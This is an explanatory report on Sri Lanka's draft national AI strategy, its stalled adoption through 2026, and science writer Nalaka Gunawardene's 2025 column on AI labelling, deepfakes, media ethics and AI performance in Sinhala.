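# Nalaka Gunawardene on Sri Lanka's national AI policy and strategy drafts

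## Sri Lanka's AI strategy drafts and Gunawardene's public record

Nalaka Gunawardene is a Sri Lankan science writer and media analyst who writes about technology, media and public policy. In 2024 the Sri Lankan government published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in March, assessing the country's position, and a draft national strategy, *AI Sri Lanka 2028*, dated July. No public comment by Gunawardene on either document has been found in English or Sinhala, though his blog archive, panel talks or social media posts may contain one. In May 2025 he published a newspaper column on AI in the news media. It covers some of the same subjects as the two documents, but he did not make that comparison himself.

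Gunawardene trained as a science communicator and worked for several years as a journalist for English-language newspapers, radio and television in Sri Lanka before moving into development communication. According to the biography on his website, he directed TVE Asia Pacific, a non-profit producer of video and online material on science and development, from 2003 to 2010, and then became a consultant on subjects such as disaster risk, climate adaptation and water. From 2017 to 2020 he was Sri Lanka adviser to International Media Support, a media development organisation, and led a national survey of where Sri Lankans get their news and how much they trust it. Between 2011 and 2020 he wrote columns for three national newspapers, including *Ceylon Today* in English and *Ravaya* in Sinhala. Two of his past clients, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Colombo think tank LIRNEasia, later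 took part in the work on the AI strategy, but his biography mentions no role in it for him.

### From committee to draft strategy

The policy began with Ranil Wickremesinghe, then president. The President's Office reported that he told Ministry of Technology officials to form a task force of AI experts and write a concept paper on wider use of AI in agriculture, education, health, fisheries and industry. In 2023 he appointed the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for AI (CFSAI), whose volunteer members came from government, business, universities and civil society. It was in place by November 2023, when UNDP's *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quoted the state minister of technology, Kanaka Herath, as having "already established the AI committee". UNDP was then starting its own assessment of the country's readiness for AI.

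The committee's first substantial product was the White Paper of March 2024, which analysed the state of AI in Sri Lanka and outlined a vision for the strategy. The government took comments on it until 26 April. The notice inviting those comments, now on the website of Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy, also describes a pilot of AI clubs for grades 5 to 8 in 100 schools, part of a 2024–2028 strategy that the CFSAI was still drafting. The 2024 national budget had set aside money for AI before the strategy was written, to fund some early successes and start on longer-term foundations. The draft strategy, the Ministry of Technology's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), gives the amount as Rs 1.5 billion. Weerasinghe's newspaper report of September 2024, *New National Artificial Intelligence Strategy aligns with national and international best practices*, gives it as Rs 1 billion, but the official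 figure is safer to use.

UNDP helped to pay for the draft strategy and supplied some of the people who wrote it. Sri Lanka ranked 95th of 193 countries in the 2023 index of government readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, up ten places from the year before. In the draft, the committee attributed most of that rise to the government's indication that it would write a strategy.

The committee divided the work into three areas:

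- Foundations, by which it meant data, skills, infrastructure, research and development, and public awareness.
- Adoption of AI, in public services such as health care, education, agriculture and transport, and in private business, with particular attention to small firms.
- Safety and trust, which takes in governance, responsible practice by organisations that build or use AI, and public engagement.

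Seven principles apply throughout: inclusivity and responsibility; trustworthiness and transparency; human-centricity; a focus on adoption and impact; agile and adaptive governance; collaboration and global engagement; and sustainability and future-readiness. Most are too general to settle a policy dispute. The fifth, agile and adaptive governance, has the clearest consequences for regulation. Under it, the committee proposed to begin with "a minimal set of necessary safeguards" and add to them as the authorities gained experience. The committee reasoned that Sri Lanka still used little AI and had little experience governing it. The first step would be a Responsible AI Framework, a set of guidelines for ethical development.

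Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's research on data, algorithms and policy, describes this as a phased soft law approach, meaning one that uses guidelines, standards and codes without binding legal force. In an interview with Munasinghe (2025), in *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*, Chandana explained that the guidance would sit alongside existing binding laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act, and that regulators would find the real gaps by applying those laws to AI first. He defended the approach on grounds of capacity, since the European Union has struggled to finalise and implement its comprehensive AI Act and Sri Lanka has far fewer regulators. But he disagreed with the committee's premise that AI was still rare in the country. He said firms in health, retail, transport and finance were already using it, so the risks were already present too. That view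 is compatible with favouring soft law, but it makes delay harder to justify.

To run the strategy the committee proposed a National Centre for AI, under a Digital Transformation Agency that the government had yet to create.

### Cabinet approval and public consultation

Romesh Ranawana, who chaired the CFSAI, ended his foreword to the draft by asking for several months of public consultation, open to companies and individuals, before the government adopted the text.

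The Cabinet did not wait for it and on 26 August 2024 approved a proposal from Wickremesinghe, as minister of technology, to implement the national AI strategy, according to the Cabinet of Ministers' *Cabinet Decisions taken at the Cabinet Meeting conducted on 26-08-2024* (2024). Officials launched the strategy that week and handed Wickremesinghe a copy. A source in the Presidential Secretariat told Weerasinghe about the scientists and engineers on the staff of the National Centre for AI, which the draft had only proposed.

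On 7 September, the Ministry of Technology opened the draft for public comment. DataGuidance's *Ministry of Technology opens draft national strategy on AI for public consultation* (2024) gives the original consultation period as four months, ending on 6 January 2025. The government had approved the strategy for implementation twelve days before it asked the public for comments. Perhaps ministers meant to approve the general programme and leave the wording open, but nothing in the published Cabinet decision indicates this.

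Sri Lanka elected a new government later in September. In November it set up a Ministry of Digital Economy, which took over the consultation and extended it. Some groups kept to the original deadline, including Access Now (2025), an international digital rights organisation, which addressed its comments to the CFSAI on 6 January. Three days later the ministry and UNDP held a consultation meeting at Water's Edge, a conference venue just outside Colombo. The ministry's *Shaping Sri Lanka's AI Future* does not list Gunawardene among the speakers. Ranawana presented the main parts of the strategy, a UNDP speaker discussed safeguards, and Chandana and Kim Eunsong of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, spoke about ethics and risk. Participants then split into groups to discuss education, health, governance and other sectors.

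The new deadline was 14 March 2025. The notice from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy invited comments by email and encouraged people to hold meetings in their own fields and send joint responses. News 1st's *Public Opinions On AI National Policy Submissions* (2025) reported on 10 January that Eranga Weeraratne, the deputy minister, said the committee responsible for the policy would prepare the final draft after the consultation.

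### No final text by December 2026

That plan ended in the summer of 2025. On 24 June, the Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA), the state body then in charge of digital projects, announced that it would dissolve its AI Advisory Committee and temporarily manage the committee's programmes itself. ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) names two new bodies that would eventually take over. GovTech, a government-owned agency, would carry out projects, and a Digital Economy Authority would set policy and govern the field once Parliament had passed a law to create it. ICTA said the new arrangement would have more staff and executive authority than the advisory committee, and that it expected to re-engage some of the advisers.

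The first item on ICTA's list of work was the "formulation" of a National AI & Data Strategy, which the Cabinet had already approved ten months earlier. Yet within the week Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, told Colombo's Sunday Times in *Building a robust AI future* that a National AI Policy was at an advanced stage after extensive public consultation. Officials used "policy" and "strategy" loosely, so he and ICTA may have meant different documents. He credited the AI Advisory Committee with leading the work. The CFSAI had dropped out of view by then, or soon would. UNDP's *Human Development progress is decelerating at an alarming rate*, also from 2025, calls it the "previous" committee and describes UNDP's help with formulating the country's first AI strategy as continuing.

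At the end of December 2025, Chandana still described the strategy as a draft. He told Munasinghe that the government had not yet released an updated version, that he expected one to become official policy soon, and that he did not foresee a change of direction. Asked what he would do first if it were up to him, he said he would publish an official strategy. He argued that it was hard to show the government was serious while the country relied on drafts, and that official status would let the state move budgets and form the bodies to carry out the work.

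Meanwhile, the government planned to spend Rs 750 million on a "National AI Drive" in 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Economy's *Performance Report 2024*. But the same report shows that the ministry used only 18 per cent of its capital budget in 2024, and none of the five projects in its progress table for that year is an AI programme.

On 9 June 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a digital economy bill to give the new framework legal powers over policymaking, regulation and enforcement in areas including AI, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026). In July the telecoms company SLT-Mobitel announced its support for a National AI Institute, a platform for government, universities and industry. Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka’s AI future* describes the institute as still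 in development. It is unclear whether it replaces the National Centre for AI that the CFSAI proposed.

No sign of an adopted revision had appeared by early December 2026. On 25 November, a columnist returned to the August 2024 Cabinet decision in Daily FT's *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka* and asked whether it was time to speed things up. Anyone who wants to call the strategy approved can point to that decision, and the ministry wrote in its performance report that Sri Lanka "has introduced" a national AI strategy. But the ministry gave a date of Cabinet approval for the separate digital economy strategy and none for the AI one. Officials also kept consulting on the text, and then formulating it, long after August 2024. The most accurate description is probably that one government approved a draft for implementation and its successor reopened it but has not yet published a final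 version.

### The May 2025 column

Gunawardene's column *Media’s AI use needs strong ethical framework and reality checks* appeared in the Daily FT, a Colombo business newspaper, on 20 May 2025. Comments on the draft strategy had closed a little over two months earlier, and ICTA took over the work five weeks later. He mentioned neither the draft nor the White Paper in the column.

Gunawardene explained that the column expands on points he made at a UNESCO South Asian conference in Kathmandu on 4 May, the day after World Press Freedom Day, whose theme that year was the effect of AI on press freedom and the media. A few dozen journalists, editors, policymakers, academics and digital rights advocates attended, and he spoke on the opening panel about policy and regulatory challenges. The column also includes several observations from fellow speakers, whom he names, but he does not always say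 how far he agrees with them, so these cannot all be quoted as his own views.

He writes about the news media of South Asia, with Sri Lanka as one case among several, and most of his advice is for journalists and media managers. He covers what AI can do for reporters, the labelling of AI-made content, fakes in politics, weak ethics in some media houses, and the poor performance of AI tools in languages such as Sinhala. He also wants the region's media to join global discussions of AI governance.

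Much of this concerns generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. Gunawardene contrasts ChatGPT and similar products with older services such as Google search, which help people find and rank existing material. He points out that journalists have used the older kind of AI for more than two decades, knowingly or not. The CFSAI's plans cover a much wider field, including hospitals, farms and government offices, but the news media is not among the sectors it chose for early projects.

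Gunawardene thinks it is a mistake either to be dazzled by new technology or to imagine the worst. Printing put medieval copyists out of work and then created new kinds of jobs. Today's technologies change faster and have more unintended consequences, so he expects both benefits and harms, and wants policymakers to increase the benefits and limit the harms. The committee, writing in the aftermath of Sri Lanka's economic crisis, was more insistent. It called AI a necessity for the country's future, although it too listed dangers such as job losses and convincing fabricated content. The tone may differ because the committee was arguing for a national programme, while Gunawardene was advising newsrooms.

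## Labelling AI-made content, media ethics and rights safeguards

Much of Gunawardene's column deals with audiences who cannot tell how a picture or recording was made. He uses "synthetic content" for anything that generative AI produces and "authentic" for content that humans make. A deepfake is an image or recording convincingly fabricated or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A shallow fake misleads in the same way but is made with ordinary photo or video editing software.

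Gunawardene's distinction between "synthetic" and "authentic" content causes problems for labelling rules because it does not match the distinction between true and false. A clearly labelled AI illustration is synthetic but deceives nobody, while a photograph doctored by hand would, taken literally, count as "authentic" because a human made it.

### The argument for disclosure

Gunawardene argues that synthetic content becomes harder to recognise with each new version of the generative tools, so much of it will pass as authentic unless its makers label it. He considers this problem worst for news photographs, audio and video. No rule in Sri Lanka obliges the media to label such material, and he calls disclosure a "voluntary, ethical responsibility" that a few outlets accept and many do not. But he writes that many of South Asia's media already treat ethics as optional. Voluntary disclosure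 therefore relies on ethics that are often missing. He concludes that the media must fix their existing failings before AI makes them worse.

Gunawardene describes two failings. Some journalists and editors do not know how to handle ethical dilemmas, while some media houses deliberately avoid accountability by claiming censorship or by following the wording of a regulation but ignoring its purpose. AI lets both groups produce more content, faster. In his Daily FT column, he says that local examples abound, but he names no outlets and gives no figures for how many behave this way.

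Gunawardene gives one comic and one serious example of the harm. When Donald Trump posted an AI image of himself dressed as the pope, the Indian journalist Pankaj Pachauri observed that millions of young social media users in India believed he had succeeded Pope Francis. In November 2023, a video of a woman claiming to be Dwaraka, daughter of the separatist Tamil Tigers' leader Prabhakaran, went viral in southern India and Europe. Dwaraka is thought to have died with her family at the end of the civil war in 2009, and intelligence agencies in India and Sri Lanka called the video a deepfake. Gunawardene fears that a malicious fabrication of this kind could set off violence.

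### What India and Sri Lanka require

Gunawardene treated India as a partial exception to the region's lack of rules. He cited a March 2024 advisory from its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology "requiring" online platforms to label AI-generated content, and a January 2025 Election Commission rule that parties and candidates label AI-generated or significantly altered campaign material. The word "requiring" was too strong for the advisory. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it had no statutory force in 2024, and the ministry revised it within two weeks.

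India has since made labelling compulsory, which sharpens the contrast Gunawardene drew with it. The ministry published a draft for consultation in October 2025 and issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 (DSCI, *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026*, 2026). They took effect ten days later. Platforms must now ensure that AI-generated content carries clear labels and permanent metadata, meaning information embedded in the file itself (Business Today, *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns*, 2026). They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of its being flagged (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*). During elections that April, the Election Commission told campaigns to label synthetic or AI-altered material and name the entity it came from (News On AIR, *Election Commission urges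 responsible use of social media during ongoing elections*, 2026).

Gunawardene did not mention that Sri Lanka already had election guidelines against using AI to spread falsehoods. In its *Media Guidelines* (2024), issued for that year's presidential election, the Election Commission of Sri Lanka told administrators of websites and social media to ensure that AI programs did not spread false or intentionally distorted information about parties, candidates or elections. If someone complained, the administrators had to respond and take steps to remove the material. The Commission repeated these rules for the 2025 local elections in its *Media Guidelines under Article 104B(5)(a) of the Constitution* (2025). The rules apply only during an election period, and none of those for broadcasters, websites and social media requires a label, so he was right that labelling was voluntary.

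In practice it made little difference. Sanjana Hattotuwa, a disinformation researcher, said in *Elections and info disorders* (Samaraweera, 2026) that page administrators ignored the 2024 guidelines and that the Commission lacked the technical capacity to monitor them. In 2026 the Commission still depended on outside groups to communicate with the platforms, according to The Daily Morning.

There is no sign that Sri Lanka has made labelling AI-made content mandatory since the column was published. A media bill gazetted in June 2026 may change the rules. Lanka Newspapers' *Digital Rights Group Sounds Alarm Over New Media Bill's Threat* (2026) reports that social media advocates fear the bill could harm online freedom.

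### The Paris Charter

As a starting point for the region's media, Gunawardene recommends the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which 16 media rights and media development organisations adopted in November 2023. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, led the process, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, headed the experts who drafted it. He reduces its ten principles to four points:

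- Ethics must govern the media's choices of technology.
- Humans must make all the editorial decisions.
- The media must help society to tell authentic from synthetic content with confidence.
- The media must take part in global AI governance and defend the viability of journalism when they negotiate with technology companies.

He says South Asian media could adopt the charter, adapt it or write their own, as long as journalists and media managers, not "theory-laden media academics", drive the process.

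But the charter is voluntary, and Gunawardene does not explain why an outlet that ignores its existing ethical duties would honour ten more principles. The best reply his text allows is that the charter would help with the two failings he describes. Journalists who do not know what to do would have a short text to work from, and media houses that complain of censorship would find it harder to make that complaint about rules their own profession had written. The Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, which has many South Asian broadcasters as members, was among the first signatories. A binding rule would not be a sure remedy either, since he remarks that some outlets comply with regulations only in form.

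The reply works for the ignorant and the hesitant, but not for an owner who profits from deception and has no reputation to lose. Under the editors' code of the Press Complaints Commission of Sri Lanka, the media must already take all reasonable care not to publish misleading or distorting images, whatever tool produced them. A publication that breaches the code must print the Commission's ruling in full. If Gunawardene is right about the state of the media, that penalty has not been enough, and a charter without it would probably do less.

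Others have tried to strengthen voluntary standards. Verité Research's *Proposal for a National Media Guideline* (2025) recommends continuous training, with benchmarks that would turn the guideline into measurable newsroom practices. Frontpage reported that South Asian Women in Media Sri Lanka took draft guidelines on AI to a deputy minister and then to eight media organisations, including the state broadcaster Rupavahini. Ameresekere (2026), in *Roundtable Discussion on AI, Media and Misinformation*, describes a partnership that uses language models to rank each day's news articles by their risk of unethical reporting, so that human reviewers can check the riskiest first. Publishing the reviewers' findings could embarrass careless outlets without giving the state power over what they print.

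That last point matters in Sri Lanka. In *ICJ calls for repeal or substantial revision of Online Safety Act*, the International Commission of Jurists argued in September 2025 that the country's 2024 Online Safety Act was likely to undermine human rights and shrink civic space. Amendments to the Act were almost complete by early 2026, according to Sri Lanka Brief. A compulsory labelling law would have to avoid the same faults.

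### Shallow fakes and the 2024 elections

Gunawardene told the Kathmandu conference that in many South Asian situations nobody needs an elaborate deepfake to mislead the public. He had expected many political deepfakes in Sri Lanka's presidential and parliamentary elections of late 2024, but he writes that shallow fakes were more common and "arguably just as effective" in misleading some voters. The Nepali journalist Deepak Adhikari agreed that people had exaggerated the danger of AI-generated disinformation.

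If he is right, a rule that covers only AI-made content leaves a large gap. Suppose a campaign wants voters to believe that a rival candidate dined with a smuggler. One volunteer uses an image generator to make a photograph of the dinner. Another uses ordinary editing software to cut the candidate out of a wedding picture and paste him in beside the smuggler. Voters see the same lie, but the rule requires a label only on the generated picture. People who have learned to look for AI labels may trust the edited picture more because it has none.

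A rule closes the gap if it applies to what a picture falsely shows, however the picture was made. Singapore bans manipulated online election advertising that contains realistic but false representations of candidates, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), and such a ban would cover both pictures. The European Union's disclosure duty, in force since August 2026, applies to those who use AI systems to generate deepfakes, so it would not cover the pasted one. Sri Lanka's election guidelines address this problem better than their record suggests. Alongside the rule on AI programs, the Election Commission of Sri Lanka included a rule against spreading "distorted photos" of candidates, which does not specify a tool. Gunawardene did not discuss how to word such a rule, though his remarks on shallow fakes support the broader kind.

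No published study appears to have compared the numbers of deepfakes and shallow fakes in the 2024 elections, and Gunawardene gives no figures himself. The evidence from the time is thin but fits his account. In the Daily Mirror's *AI generated election related videos*, a source familiar with the monitoring of social media said that AI-generated videos of some candidates were circulating in early September, some of them comic head swaps. The source added that the Election Commission was not seeing well-organised disinformation against any one candidate.

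Democracy Reporting International, a non-partisan organisation that works on elections, rated the danger from generative AI as high in regulation, which it considered weak, moderate to high in the media and in society, and moderate but rising in politics. It also found that documented cases of AI misuse remained limited, according to Daily FT's *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026). That finding is consistent with Gunawardene's account of 2024, but the organisation drew a more urgent conclusion, calling for clear, enforceable rules on AI-generated political content, particularly during elections.

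*Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for alarm, based on three-hour online workshops with 49 people in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. The 15 Sri Lankans were journalists, educators, technologists and staff of non-governmental organisations. In April 2025 they tried to spot fakes, described cases they knew of, and worked through a scenario in which a deepfake of a politician confessing to election fraud spreads on WhatsApp days before a vote. Even those with long digital experience struggled to recognise AI-made political images set in a familiar news context. Participants described fabricated videos of politicians circulating in Sinhala and Tamil, and synthetic content that had a silencing effect on women candidates. One technologist showed that a manipulated political item in Sinhala had stayed online for weeks despite repeated reports,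 while platforms removed similar material in English within hours.

These accounts make it hard to dismiss deepfakes as hype. But the workshops cannot show which kind of fake was more common, because the researchers recruited people who deal with such material professionally and asked them about deepfakes. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that the participants do not represent the wider population.

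Hattotuwa's research on the same elections suggests that both kinds of fake may have mattered less than how campaigns spread their material. He told Samaraweera that campaigns used networks of Facebook pages, many of them built for gossip or entertainment, to post the same partisan content at the same time. Campaigns paid the pages' administrators in cash, so the posts never appeared in the platforms' records of political advertising. Much of the content made no false claims but stirred fear or anger. Some was fabricated, such as false postal vote results in professional-looking graphics, which anyone could make without AI. These findings support the broader advice Gunawardene took from his exchange with Adhikari, to look at everything people read and hear and not only at AI. They also mean that even a perfect labelling rule would not have affected most of this activity.

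*Manufacturing Perception*, by the election monitor PAFFREL, treats doctored images and AI propaganda in Sri Lankan politics as one problem. It notes that audiences often see both without clear labels.

The balance may have shifted since 2024. In June 2026 Sri Lanka's computer emergency team warned of a rise in deepfake videos promoting financial scams, and complaints of online financial fraud of all kinds had already reached 360 that year, according to Daily FT's *SLCERT warns of AI deepfake investment scams* (2026). One earlier fake showed President Anura Kumara Dissanayake endorsing a fraudulent investment scheme. Political campaigners have different aims from scammers but can use the same tools, so Gunawardene's observation about one election season is a poor guide to the next.

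### Rights in the draft strategy

The CFSAI saw the same problem. Its draft strategy warned that generative AI could speed up the spread of misleading and harmful material, and said any regulation must leave room for freedom of expression and access to information. But its chapter on safety does not propose labelling synthetic content. It proposes mandatory disclosure for AI systems in "critical domains", a term it does not define, along with explanations of how the systems work and human involvement where necessary. Disclosing that an AI system helped with a patient's diagnosis is a different duty from labelling an AI-generated photograph for readers.

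The committee was more definite about redress. The people or organisations that design, develop and deploy an AI system would be responsible for it, and anyone it harmed should be able to contest the outcome and have a clear route to a remedy. The draft from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Technology also promises closer oversight of higher-risk uses, regular audits, and channels for citizens to report concerns. Most of this depends on a governance framework that the authorities would write later, and until they do, citizens have no office to complain to and no deadline for an answer.

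In its January 2025 submission, Access Now welcomed the principles but criticised this weakness. It objected to the committee's aim of "rapid acceleration", arguing that this would put speed before responsibility, and asked for human rights to be made a separate core principle. The committee wanted quick results in health care, education and public services, the areas that Access Now thought needed the strongest safeguards. As a warning, Access Now cited the Netherlands, where the government used an algorithm to profile applicants for childcare benefits and treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of fraud. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned in 2021.

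It also found a gap in existing law. Under the Personal Data Protection Act, a person can ask for a review of a decision only if it rests solely on automated processing and has, or is likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on their legal rights. The body that made the decision can refuse the review, and the Act doesn't guarantee a right to an explanation, although the committee had promised explainable AI. If software scores a benefit claim and an official signs off the score, the decision is not solely automated, so the claimant may lose the right to request a review. Access Now wanted the law to cover largely automated decisions and to let people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them.

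Its other main demands were:

- a public register of every AI system that government bodies develop or use, showing its purpose, whom it affects, who built it and whom to contact about errors;
- bans on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, such as indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places;
- a permanent office for public engagement, with a duty to respond to what people tell it;
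- a legal framework to hold private AI companies accountable.

Some of this overlaps with Gunawardene's concerns, although neither he nor Access Now made the connection. Both want people to know when AI has shaped what reaches them. The Paris Charter leaves editorial decisions to humans, and Access Now asks for the same in decisions about welfare and other public services. Gunawardene also warns that AI can amplify bias and make it easier to spy on journalists and their sources, which is close to Access Now's concern about surveillance.

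But he proposed no bans, and he wrote nothing in the column about public registers, a right to explanation, or redress for people wronged by a government system. His remedies are for newsrooms. None of Access Now's eight recommendations deals with labelling or deepfakes, so even if all eight were adopted, a newspaper could still print a synthetic photograph without saying so.

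## Data, local languages and a say in making the rules

Near the end of his column, Gunawardene writes that South Asian journalists often lack machine-readable data and that AI tools work worse in Sinhala and other local languages than in English. A newsroom can therefore get little use out of AI even if it follows every labelling rule. He wants the region's media to raise these problems in international discussions of AI governance.

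### Paper files and withheld data

Gunawardene cites Helani Galpaya, chief executive of LIRNEasia and a fellow panellist in Kathmandu, as saying that a good portion of South Asia's public data is not in digital or machine-readable form. Many government agencies still collect and store data on paper, and Gunawardene writes in his Daily FT column that journalists cannot use AI tools to analyse it. He adds that agencies keep some digital data off the web because of "absurd bureaucratic limitations".

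Suppose a reporter suspects that a ministry gives most of its road repair contracts to a few firms, and the contracts are in 500 paper files. If the ministry published them as a spreadsheet, she could ask an AI tool to add up the payments to each firm and check the totals the same afternoon. With paper, she first has to get the files, perhaps through a request under the Right to Information Act. Then she has to photograph every page and convert the photographs to text with optical character recognition (OCR) software before she can ask the AI tool for the totals.

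OCR for printed Sinhala is now good. *Cross-Temporal Sinhala OCR* (2026) describes a model, trained on pages of Sri Lankan Acts, that misread 1.05 per cent of characters on 202 test pages, compared with 2.06 per cent for Google's Document AI and 10.69 per cent for the free program Tesseract. On a page of 2,000 characters, that is about 21, 41 and 214 mistakes. The reporter can usually guess a misspelt word, but one wrong digit can turn a payment of Rs 1 million into Rs 7 million, so she would have to check the sums against her photographs. Her files may also contain handwriting, which a test on printed Acts doesn't cover. *Zero-shot OCR Accuracy of Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), which compares tools on Sinhala and Tamil, notes that Document AI can extract handwritten text but that at least one open-source alternative reads only print.

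"Cannot" is too strong for a reporter who has the paper in her hands. She mostly lacks time and money. No improvement in the software will help a reporter who never gets the files.

The CFSAI saw much the same problem. In the Ministry of Technology's draft strategy, the committee admitted that the government's open data portal had fallen into disuse. It also cited a 2021 study that ranked Sri Lanka last among 15 South and East Asian economies for putting key datasets online in a usable form. It proposed to revive the portal in the first year, appoint data officers across government, and finish several policies on how agencies classify and share information. These steps would help with data that agencies already hold digitally but do not publish. They would do less for the reporter with 500 files. The committee called for more digitisation, but the key initiatives in its data chapter include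 no programme to scan old records.

The policies have made little visible progress. A lawyer and research fellow at LIRNEasia writes in Daily FT's *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation* (2026) that the National Data Sharing Policy has been a draft for more than a decade, and that a draft policy on classifying information has also long gone unadopted. The lawyer argues that Sri Lanka has enough policy frameworks and should now review them, along with how agencies store and structure their data.

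The committee's plans for skills cover journalists only indirectly. It wanted 50 per cent more AI professionals and proposed training for AI developers, business leaders, public officials, specialists in other fields, and the general public. A reporter could count as a specialist and take one of the planned online courses, but the committee treated the media mainly as a channel for public awareness campaigns. Gunawardene writes of journalists "willing to learn and upskill themselves" and does not ask for a state training scheme. The only call for training in his column comes from Kalindu Karunaratne, a news manager at a Sri Lankan broadcaster.

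### How well AI works in Sinhala

Gunawardene suggests giving ChatGPT the same prompt in English and in a local language and comparing the answers. He attributes the difference to a shortage of text and other linguistic data for training AI, which is why researchers call Sinhala a low-resource language. He thinks the gap may narrow in time.

Researchers have since run more careful versions of his test. *LKValues* (2026) tests models on Sri Lankan social values. The small Chinese model Qwen3-8B scored 88.4 per cent in English and 60.7 per cent in Sinhala, while Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.4 and 63.9 per cent.

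*SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on more than 7,000 multiple-choice questions from Sri Lankan school exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 67.65 per cent, ahead of GPT-4o at 62.95 per cent, while the best open model scored 41.18 per cent. Some small models scored around 22 per cent, about the same as guessing. Weak Sinhala may not be the only reason for the low scores, because many questions cover local history, religion and arts that a model might not know in any language.

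AI seems to have more difficulty writing Sinhala than reading it. For *EnSiTa* (2026), researchers trained models to translate between English, Sinhala and Tamil, and scored the results by how closely they matched reference translations. The average score was 42.7 into English, 37.9 into Tamil and 31.3 into Sinhala. To rule out harder texts as the cause, the researchers used the same sentence pairs to test translation in both directions between Sinhala and Tamil. Translation into Tamil scored higher in 17 of 19 comparisons. Scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but failures in training also suggested that Sinhala was harder to write. One small model, Gemma-1B, collapsed into useless output 73 times, every time while learning to write Sinhala. If chatbots share this weakness, the reporter with the paper files would do better to use AI to read her Sinhala documents than to write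 her Sinhala article.

Most of these models are old or small. *Sinhala Physical Common Sense Reasoning Dataset for Global PIQA* (2026) reports a newer result of 64.5 per cent for GPT-5 on questions about everyday physical situations. But the researchers also write that they used GPT-5 mini, so the score probably belongs to that smaller model, and they tested it only once. No published Sinhala test appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may have closed much of the gap, so anyone who repeats Gunawardene's claim today should rerun his test first.

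The CFSAI wanted open-source Sinhala and Tamil datasets, language models for both languages, and chatbots to help people use government services. Some of this is under way. Mohanty (2026) reports in *AI Governance in South Asia* that the government has invited companies to develop a chatbot in Sinhala, Tamil and English. In July 2025 the government signed a collaboration agreement with AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka and Singapore Sign MoU on Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. Ameresekere reports that LIRNEasia has published collections of Sinhala text, including colloquial language and local news, and built an AI tool for fact-checkers.

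Romesh Ranawana, the CFSAI's chair, announced in autumn 2025 that the Digital Economy Ministry had begun work on public Sinhala datasets. He put regular use of generative AI at 5 per cent in Sri Lanka, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in India, and blamed the difference largely on tools that do not suit local languages and culture. In *Localisation key to unlocking Sri Lanka's AI potential*, De Silva (2025) names no survey behind those figures. Ranawana thought the full job would take at least five or six years, but saw no reason to wait because Google Translate was already good enough for simple classroom systems. Newsrooms need greater accuracy than that, particularly when they publish in Sinhala.

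### Who speaks for the media

Gunawardene concludes that South Asia's media, from digital startups to long-established newspapers, must stay engaged in global discussions of internet and AI governance. If they do not, he warns, "no one else would speak for us". At home, he wants journalists and media managers to lead in choosing or writing their own rules on AI, as his advice on the Paris Charter shows.

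No source shows Gunawardene asking the government to consult the public on its draft strategy. Both demands could be met without public consultation on national AI policy, since a newspaper could send an editor to international forums and adopt a good code while the government wrote its strategy in private.

He does not name a forum that the media should join or explain how a struggling newspaper would pay to attend. It was also not quite true in 2026 that nobody else spoke for countries like Sri Lanka. President Dissanayake attended the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka Reaffirms Commitment to Responsible AI and Deepens Bilateral Engagements*. In July his adviser Hans Wijayasuriya addressed the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. He called for "Sovereign AI", meaning that countries should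 be able to use AI in ways that fit their own priorities, cultures and languages without giving up independence or sensitive data. He also described plans to build language models, speech recognition and translation into Sri Lanka's public digital systems.

Eranga Weeraratne, the deputy minister, made a similar argument to Gunawardene's that month at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, though he made it for governments. Sudusinghe (2026), in *Sri Lanka at WAIC 2026*, reports that he asked for developing countries to help write the rules from the start instead of adopting other people's, and said they would need technical capacity to carry out any global safety rules.

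So local languages have had an official advocate, but the press has been less visible. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sri Lanka marks high-level engagement at the World's largest AI Summits* lists diplomats and the head of the telecoms regulator, but no journalists, as accompanying Wijayasuriya in Geneva. A government can argue sincerely for better Sinhala tools, but it is poorly placed to represent reporters who fear that the state will use AI to find their sources. Gunawardene is right that the media must speak for themselves on such matters.

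### How open the consultation was

The government gave the public four months to comment on the draft strategy, as DataGuidance reported, and the Ministry of Digital Economy later added just over two more. This met Ranawana's request for several months. Language was a bigger obstacle. The published draft is in English, and no Sinhala or Tamil translation appears to be available, though the ministry may have circulated one. Without a translation, people who read only Sinhala or Tamil had to rely on meetings and news reports to learn what the government was proposing. The committee had promised an "inclusive" approach to public consultation and educational material in both languages.

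Industry was involved early. In his foreword, Ranawana thanked the World Bank, the Ceylon Chamber of Commerce, two technology industry associations and two computer societies for helping develop the strategy. The list includes no media organisation, and Gunawardene is not a member of the committee. The ministry wrote that the January 2025 meeting at Water's Edge brought together "all key stakeholders", but the speakers it named came from government, UN agencies, the CFSAI and LIRNEasia.

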